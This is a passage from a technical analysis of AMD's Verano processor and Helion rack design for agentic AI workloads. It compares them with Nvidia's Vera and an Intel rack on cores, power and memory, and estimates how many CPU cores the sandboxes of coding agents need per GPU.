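By July AMD was comparing racks limited to 100 kilowatts, which raised its lead in cores from 1.6 times to 2.08 times. Nvidia's rack exceeds that limit because its 256 Vera processors alone would need 115 kilowatts, at 450 watts each. The comparison therefore leaves out some of those processors.

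The estimates per core are more useful for thinking about Verano, because they include models with similar numbers of cores. Multiplying by the number of cores gives the performance of each whole processor relative to Vera:

64 cores: 64 × 1.27 ÷ 88 = 0.92

96 cores: 96 × 1.11 ÷ 88 = 1.21

A straight line between them would put a 72-core processor almost exactly level with Vera, but this is not a reliable forecast for Verano. The Venice models can have twice Verano's memory bandwidth, so programs that depend on memory would lower the result. Verano's higher clock speed of 5.3 GHz could raise it slightly. The starting figures are also a competitor's estimates of a chip that it had not yet begun to sell.

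"Agents per watt" is really threads per watt. At the platform's limit of 500 watts, the dense Verano has 0.77 threads per watt and the fast one has 0.29, while Vera has 0.39. The fast Verano would have to run at about 370 watts to match Vera. AMD could fairly object that a GPU host needs speed more than threads, but in that case threads per watt wouldn't show that Verano beats Vera either.

Nvidia's figures should be read with similar caution. In *Helping Normalize NVIDIA Vera to AMD EPYC*, Kennedy (2026) finds Vera very interesting and expects it to sell well, but writes that Nvidia took "some fairly significant liberties" in framing its performance. Kennedy runs ServeTheHome, a site that has tested server processors for many years.

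Nothing published so far shows whether Verano or Vera is faster. Vera has higher memory bandwidth, and the dense Verano has more than twice as many cores. But how well either keeps GPUs busy also depends on software, delays across the link and how much work goes back from the GPUs to the host. Even after Verano goes on sale, testers won't be able to connect both processors to the same GPU at full link speed, so they will have to compare complete racks, in which the GPUs account for most of the difference.

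## Verano's role in Helion racks

Nvidia sells racks that contain only Vera processors, partly to run AI agents. AMD's equivalent is Helion, a reference design it announced on 12 October 2026. The first Helion racks use Venice, but readers could easily mistake Helion for a Verano rack because Lisa Su first showed Verano on the day Helion was announced, and AMD later mentioned Helion on a slide about Verano. AMD has disclosed very little about Verano's role in Helion.

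### What AMD announced

*AMD Helion brings agentic AI compute at rack scale* (Gibson, 2026) describes two example Helion racks from AMD's announcement. A CPU-only rack, for the largest cloud companies, has up to 32,768 sixth-generation EPYC cores and runs the agents' code and tools, while the models run on GPUs in other racks. An "all-in-one" rack, for other companies, combines EPYC servers, servers with AMD's Instinct MI350P GPUs and general-purpose servers. AMD says it offers both because personal agents, business applications and code execution need different mixtures of hardware. It promises customers "virtually any configuration", with liquid or air cooling.

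The mixed rack holds up to 16 GPUs and has a network capacity of up to 102.4 terabits per second (12.8 TB/s), according to ServerNews' *AMD «загнала» ИИ-агентов в стойку Helion* (2026). Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 network switch chip has the same capacity, so the figure probably describes a single switch. It is about a twentieth of the 260 TB/s that AMD quotes for the network between the GPUs in Helios. Neither the announcement nor ServerNews gives a core count for the mixed rack.

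Some coverage combines the two example racks into one. The summary of *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a single rack with up to 32,768 cores and 16 GPUs, and one version of the article's headline adds 74 petaflops (74 quadrillion calculations per second). The cores belong to the CPU-only rack and the GPUs to the mixed one. The petaflops must also come from the GPUs, at about 4.6 each.

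Helion is 44 units high, or about 2.1 metres, and follows the Open Rack v3 standard, although Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers* names version 4. A full CPU-only rack needs 128 of the largest Venice processors, which is nearly three per unit of height before allowing space for switches and power supplies.

박 (2026) reports in *AMD, AI 에이전트용 서버 랙 공개…CPU·GPU 필요에 따라 조합* that Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and Hon Hai (Foxconn) plan to support the design. AMD intends to give the specification to OCP, so other companies could also build on it.

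AMD planned to make Helion configurations available in November 2026, but Tom's Hardware wrote that the design would ship in 2027. Both could be right if server makers started taking orders in November but will deliver complete racks later. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *AMD's Helion Range Has More Than 10 Certified Rack Models* (2026) reported that the range already included more than 10 certified models. That would suggest AMD kept to its schedule, but the article is very short, names no source and doesn't mention deliveries.

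### Power and cooling

AMD's October slides did not mention power or cooling, as the headline of Udinmwen's article points out. In the announcement, AMD promised liquid-cooled and air-cooled versions but gave no power figure for either. EconoTimes later put the CPU racks at about 120 kilowatts with liquid cooling and 60 kilowatts with air cooling.

Arithmetic makes the 120 kilowatts believable. The fastest 256-core Venice, the EPYC 9996, uses 600 watts:

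128 × 600 W = 76.8 kW

This leaves about 43 kilowatts for everything else, or 338 watts per processor. Sixteen DDR5 modules at 10 watts each would use 160 watts of that, and the rest has to cover networking, storage, pumps and power supply losses.

The air-cooled rack can't hold 128 of these processors. If each processor and its share of the other parts again use about 938 watts, 60 kilowatts is enough for 64 processors, or 16,384 cores. The 400-watt EPYC 9956 doesn't solve the problem, because 128 of them would use 51.2 kilowatts, leaving only 69 watts per processor for the other parts. The advertised 32,768 cores therefore almost certainly need liquid cooling.

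Helion's power needs and width weaken AMD's claim that it lets customers run agents "in the IT infrastructure they already have". Racks in ordinary company data centres usually draw less than 20 kilowatts, so even the air-cooled version would need about three times the usual power and cooling. Open Rack equipment is also wider than the 19-inch equipment most companies own. Udinmwen's headline warns that the rack could be too much for traditional data centres, which is probably correct for a full rack, though a company could still install a partly filled one.

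Helion doesn't have the most cores per rack either. At the same summit, Intel showed racks with more than 46,000 cores at 133.45 kilowatts. That count is consistent with 160 of Intel's 288-core Xeon 6+ processors, which would total 46,080 cores.

| | Helion, CPU-only | Intel's rack |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 32,768 | About 46,000 |
| Threads | 65,536 | About 46,000 |
| Power | About 120 kW | 133.45 kW |
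| Power per core | 3.7 W | 2.9 W |
| Power per thread | 1.8 W | 2.9 W |

The thread count for Intel assumes the Xeon 6+, whose efficiency cores run one thread each. Intel leads on cores per watt and AMD on threads per watt, so each company can claim the denser rack. Neither measure shows which rack finishes more work, because counting threads overstates AMD's performance and counting cores overstates that of Intel, whose cores are individually slower than Zen 6C.

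### Helion and Helios

Helion and Helios, AMD's GPU rack, have names that differ by one letter, and AMD presents both racks as open designs based on OCP specifications. *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores* (Killian, 2026) gives the outer widths as roughly 24 inches (61 cm) for Helion and 48 inches (122 cm) for Helios.

| | Helion, CPU-only | Helion, mixed | Helios |
|---|---|---|---|
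| Main job | Running agents' code and tools | Agents and models for one company | Training and running large models |
| GPUs | None | Up to 16 MI350P | 72 MI455X |
| CPUs | Up to 128 Venice | EPYC, number not given | 18 Venice |
| Successor | None announced | None announced | Helios 500, with Verano |

Killian says the rack is smaller because agents depend much less on GPUs than tasks such as image generation do. This is true of the ratio between CPU and GPU work, but agents still need large models that run on GPUs, so a CPU-only Helion can't generate an agent's reasoning. A cloud company would connect it to GPU racks, quite possibly Helios racks, so Helion and Helios are more likely to be sold together than to compete.

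### What one tool call asks of a CPU

Agents need CPUs both before and after the GPU runs, as Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* points out. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program:

1. An ordinary program called the orchestrator, which runs on a CPU, collects the user's request, the relevant code and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model.
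2. The model, on a GPU, writes a short instruction to run the program's tests.
3. The orchestrator reads the instruction and checks that the agent has permission to do this.
4. A CPU server starts a sandbox, copies the code into it and installs the software that the tests need.
5. The sandbox compiles the program and runs the tests. This may take seconds or minutes and can keep one or more cores fully busy.
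6. The orchestrator collects the output, cuts it down to a manageable length and adds it to the conversation.
7. The model reads the result and chooses the next step, which is often another tool call.

The GPU works only in steps 2 and 7. It doesn't have to sit idle in between, because it can write text for other agents while this one waits for its tests. That is why the number of cores matters so much. A GPU that serves many agents keeps many sandboxes busy at once:

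**cores per GPU = agents the GPU writes for at once × (tool time ÷ writing time) × cores per tool**

For example, let one GPU write for 64 agents at a time. Each agent needs 5 seconds of writing, followed by 15 seconds of testing on one core. For every agent that is waiting for the model, three others are running tests:

64 × (15 ÷ 5) × 1 = 192 cores

The 72 GPUs of a Helios rack would then need 13,824 cores for sandboxes. Its 18 host processors would have only 4,608 cores, even if all were the 256-core model. One full Helion rack could serve about 170 GPUs, or 2.4 Helios racks.

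The example is fairly realistic in its power use. At 246 kilowatts per Helios rack, 2.4 racks use about 580 kilowatts, and the 120 kilowatts for Helion are 21% of that. By comparison, the CPU and storage building at the Microsoft site for OpenAI has 16% as much power as the GPU cluster.

However, the result depends heavily on what the tools do. An agent that requests a web page mostly waits for a distant server, so its sandbox hardly uses the core. If the tools in the example kept a core busy for only a tenth of the 15 seconds, about 19 cores per GPU would be enough. A rack like Helion is therefore much more useful to buyers who run coding agents than to buyers whose agents mostly search the web.

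Analysts interviewed in *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs* (Thomas, 2026) expect that putting the sandboxes in a separate rack will make better use of the GPUs, since operators can add CPUs without buying more GPUs. But they warn that the extra network traffic could complicate installation and reduce the savings. The text that passes between a model and its tools is small, so most of the traffic probably comes from loading software into the sandboxes. If 32,768 sandboxes each load 1 GB of software over four 800-gigabit links, loading takes at least 82 seconds. Operators can avoid most of this traffic by keeping copies of common software inside the rack.

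### Measurements of agents on CPUs

Manufacturers have an interest in predicting high demand for CPUs, so measurements are more useful than their forecasts. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) studies the CPU's share of the work. It first sorts agent systems by three properties: whether a language model or an ordinary program directs the work, whether the sequence of steps is fixed in advance, and whether the agent goes through one round of steps or several.

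Raj and colleagues ran five systems for the first version of their paper, titled *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*, including a document search system, a chemistry assistant and a programming agent. Tools running on the CPU took up to 90.6% of the total time. With many requests at once, the CPU also accounted for up to 44% of the dynamic energy, the energy the machine uses beyond what it needs when idle.

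If a tool running on the CPU takes 90.6% of a task's time, doubling the GPU's speed would shorten the task by less than 5%. Zen 6 cores have a 29% higher clock speed than Zen 6C cores, which would shorten the task by about 20% if the tool's speed depended only on the clock.

Both percentages are maximums, and other tasks in the study depended less on the CPU. A tool can also take a long time without using the processor much, so a large share of the time doesn't prove that a data centre needs more cores. Two of the five researchers work for Intel, which sells server CPUs. The study is good evidence that tools can take up most of an agent's running time, but it doesn't establish how many cores to install per GPU.

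One of the two machines in the later version of the paper has a 64-core Intel processor, DDR5 memory and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000. The other has a 72-core Nvidia Grace with 480 GB of LPDDR5 memory and an H200 GPU. It has the same number of cores as the fast Verano and nearly the same type of memory, so it is probably the closest thing to a Verano system that researchers have used for this kind of test. Its cores and its link to the GPU are different, though, so its results can't be treated as Verano's.

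Memory bandwidth, where Verano is weaker than Venice, has received less attention. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) examines it among other properties, and its comparison with earlier research suggests that few others had studied it fully. The researchers ran the tools and the orchestrator on the CPU of a small, powerful computer, with the model on a GPU in the same machine. This approach could show whether 4.3 GB/s per core, the dense Verano's share at full load, is enough for typical tools, but a desktop-sized machine with a few agents would strain its memory much less than a server with 192 busy cores.

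### Which Helion systems use Verano

The 32,768 cores are a Venice figure. Tom's Hardware connects them to the 256-core EPYC 9996, and the division works out exactly:

32,768 ÷ 256 = 128 processors

32,768 ÷ 192 = 170.7 processors

32,768 ÷ 72 = 455.1 processors

The dates also suggest that the first Helion racks will use Venice rather than Verano. AMD planned those racks for November 2026, and Verano is due in the second half of 2027. AMD's announcement mentions only "6th Gen AMD EPYC processors", which would technically include Verano, but ServerNews names Venice.

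The link between Verano and Helion comes from one of AMD's November slides, which two outlets describe. ServerNews writes in Russian that Verano's SB1 platform provides compatibility with nodes for AI tasks "such as Helion AI", and adds in brackets the English term "AI-Host Nodes", which is probably AMD's own wording. TecStudio writes in Portuguese that AMD cites support for AI server nodes "como o Helion" (like Helion). Neither outlet reports a specific Helion configuration, a number of processors or a date.

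AMD has therefore linked Verano to Helion in general, without specifying the CPU-only rack or the mixed one. The term "host node" suggests the mixed rack, because AMD reserved it in July for the CPU in a GPU server, and a CPU-only Helion has no GPUs to host. If AMD used the term the same way in November, it meant a Helion server that contains GPUs.

The current mixed rack would gain little from Verano, however. The MI350P is a card for a standard PCIe slot, so it can't use the 112-gigabit xGMI link, Verano's main advantage over Venice. Verano would make more sense in a later Helion rack with GPUs that support the link, but AMD has not announced one. AMD lets manufacturers combine different servers in a Helion rack, so they could add a server with Verano and those GPUs without changing the rest of the design.

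A CPU-only rack could also use dense Veranos, but 128 of them would provide 24,576 cores, a quarter fewer than the same number of Venice processors. Matching the advertised core count would take 171 Veranos. At 500 watts each, they would draw 85.5 kilowatts, compared with 76.8 kilowatts for 128 of the fastest Venice processors.

Low-power memory doesn't give Verano a clear lead here. The next table uses an assumed 10 watts for each of Venice's 16 DDR5 modules. Verano's estimate is the power of 12 such modules, taken as a comparable amount of DDR5, minus AMD's saving of 30–40%.

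| Processor | CPU power | Memory power | Total per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice, EPYC 9996 (256 cores) | 600 W | 160 W | 3.0 W |
| Venice, EPYC 9956 (256 cores) | 400 W | 160 W | 2.2 W |
| Dense Verano at the platform's limit (192 cores) | 500 W | About 78 W | 3.0 W |

At its limit, the dense Verano only matches the fastest Venice and falls well behind the economical one. It would have to run at about 340 watts to match the EPYC 9956. AMD could sell such a model, but its clock speeds would be lower.

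### One job or two

Whether Verano belongs in a CPU-only Helion rack depends on what AMD designed it for. AMD has presented it as a GPU host since July, and AMD vice-president Madhu Rangarajan described it the same way in November.

ServerNews' account of Rangarajan's interview gives the strictest version of this view, that Verano has no other task, but does not present it as a direct quotation. Rangarajan may have ruled out sandboxes, or a journalist may have overstated a more general remark.

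Several outlets describe Verano's role as AMD does. StorageReview lists it as a "Rack-scale AI host", and xpu.pub describes it as a processor for use next to GPUs. These descriptions add little support to AMD's account because both outlets rely on AMD's information. Both also wrote in July, when the only known version had 72 cores.

The other view, that the 192-core version also suits sandboxes, is inferred from the specification and has no comparable advocate. The best argument for it is that AMD recommends many threads for running agents and high frequency for hosting GPUs, and the 192-core version trades clock speed for more threads.

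Nvidia sells its Vera processor for running sandboxes, and xpu.pub considers Verano similar to Vera in core density, memory and proprietary link. If Vera can run sandboxes, there is no obvious technical reason why Verano couldn't.

Unlike Nvidia, whose current server processor has to cover every job, AMD already sells the 256-core Venice for sandboxes. So Rangarajan could be right about how AMD plans to sell Verano even if the chip can do more. The mention of Helion doesn't contradict him either, if it refers to servers with GPUs.

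The most plausible reason for the dense version is that AMD expects some customers to run agents' tools on the host itself, since 72 fast cores seem a better match for a processor that serves only as a host. With four GPUs per processor, the dense Verano has 48 cores for each GPU, a quarter of what the coding agents in the earlier example need but more than twice what agents that mostly wait for web pages need. Short tool calls on the host could run a few centimetres from the GPU, without the network traffic that worried the analysts. Both machines in the study by Raj and colleagues also pair one CPU with a GPU.

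This arrangement has two drawbacks. Busy sandboxes would compete with the GPUs for Verano's 0.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and delaying a GPU costs far more than delaying a test. Sandboxes also run unchecked code, which many operators would rather keep off the processor that controls their GPUs. Operators could limit both problems by reserving some cores and memory for the host's own work, but this would leave less of both for agents.

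For large numbers of sandboxes without GPUs nearby, Venice looks like the better choice on every figure AMD has published except memory power consumption. A cloud company might still prefer Verano if it wanted the same processor in its GPU and CPU racks, or if SOCAMM2 modules were easier to buy than DDR5.
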